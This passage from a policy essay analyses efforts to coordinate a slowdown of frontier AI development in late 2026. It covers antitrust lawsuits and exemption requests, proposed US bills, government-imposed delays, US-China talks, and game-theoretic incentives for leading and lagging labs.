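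On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. If the plaintiffs are right, companies take a legal risk even by saying "I would stop if you did", which rivals in a stag hunt need to hear from each other.

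Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. The companies later appear to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

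Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but they welcomed guidance. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance, in a business review letter, whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh other benefits against harm to competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety.

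The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the government is already revising its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Guidance may well be enough for common tests and shared safety findings, but a joint limit on speed is much harder to defend as ordinary cooperation. Legislation would avoid most of this difficulty because companies would be following a law rather than an agreement with each other. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation because, in the expert's view, the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

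### Bills that would impose a common rule

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Members of Congress have also made several proposals. The table draws on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Reason's November article on the proposed ban, and The Next Web's October report on Anthropic's draft.

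| Proposal | What could delay developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | The government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
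| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Sanders, Representative Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September, not law |
| Anthropic's draft | The government could block a model by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Circulated privately, published by Politico in October |

Only the SAFE AI Act and the proposed ban would directly limit how fast AI is developed. The other three would work model by model, so they could delay one company while its rivals carried on. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the entire takeoff at full speed in Gan's calibration.

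On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices. An order against all five would delay them together but leave foreign developers free to continue.

The federal government has already delayed individual companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order of 2 June promised a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group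 of advocates, asked the president to publish that framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Without seeing the framework, a company has little basis for expecting its rivals to face the same delay.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China have discussed AI but have not agreed to slow it. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with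 AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements.

Other governments have concentrated on oversight. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human control of AI.

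Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. The comparison works only in part. A country with enough missiles to retaliate was safe even if its rival had more, but nobody knows whether a country six months behind in AI would be safe.

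Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on such talks. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume at the slowest speed that kept them ahead. The group had argued in August that even a purely American slowdown would slow China somewhat, because China would have less to copy.

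### Does an equal delay protect incumbents?

The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", a common objection that takes its name from the business term for anything that keeps competitors out. An equal delay appeals to the leaders because nobody overtakes them while it lasts. A challenger that hoped to overtake them has to keep paying for staff and chips during the delay, and may have less money than they do. The leaders might also write the safety standards around their own methods.

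Gan replies in part that a shared limit on research would move computing power towards customers, so the companies would not be restricting what they sell as a cartel does. Gan therefore distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But customers would wait longer for better AI, and Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot show that customers would gain overall or that an exemption would be harmless.

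A better reply is that a fixed wait protects the leaders but a ceiling on capability does not. A public regulator could set the ceiling and give it an end date, which would also reduce the leaders' influence over the rules. The objection is therefore much stronger against a private agreement with no end date than against a temporary legal limit at the frontier. It also barely addresses the danger of racing. If the risk is anywhere near what Gan assumes, some protection for incumbents would be a minor drawback. If the risk is very low, there is little reason to delay anyway.

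Anthropic argues that a successful and careful company pulls its competitors towards better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's racing also induces its competitors to race, and that the standards it is pulling them towards are still badly inadequate.

### What a laggard would need

A ceiling makes followers more willing to join, but it removes the leaders' reason to offer a delay. The two-lab example shows how hard it is to satisfy both groups. Suppose A will wait a year whatever B does. If B waits too, it stays six months behind and has a 39 percent chance of the prize. If B carries on, it finishes six months ahead and has a 61 percent chance.

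Gan's prize is worth three times each lab's other business. If A is certain to wait and no catastrophe happens, carrying on would raise B's expected payoff by about 31 percent. B should therefore join the delay only if joining raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least the same proportion, for example from 50 to about 65 percent. If B were certain to wait instead, A would need an increase of only 19 percent, because A already expects most of the prize. These figures leave out discounting and assume that the waiting lab never responds.

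A shorter wait for B would help persuade it. If B waited six months and A waited twelve, they would finish at the same time, and B would need an improvement of only 13 percent. But A would give up the lead that the equal delay was meant to preserve. A could also threaten to start again if B carried on. That could persuade B without weakening A's position, provided that A would notice in time.

B would also want proof that A had stopped, since a leader that cheats is even harder to catch up with. It might agree in return for something else, such as the leader's safety research or access to other discoveries, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager examine. Amodei's plan offers China little of this kind. He wants the United States to seek coordination on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he has told Americans that pacing would preserve their lead. By agreeing, China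 would stay behind and still be denied the hardware it needs to catch up, so its main reason to agree would be fear of the technology itself.
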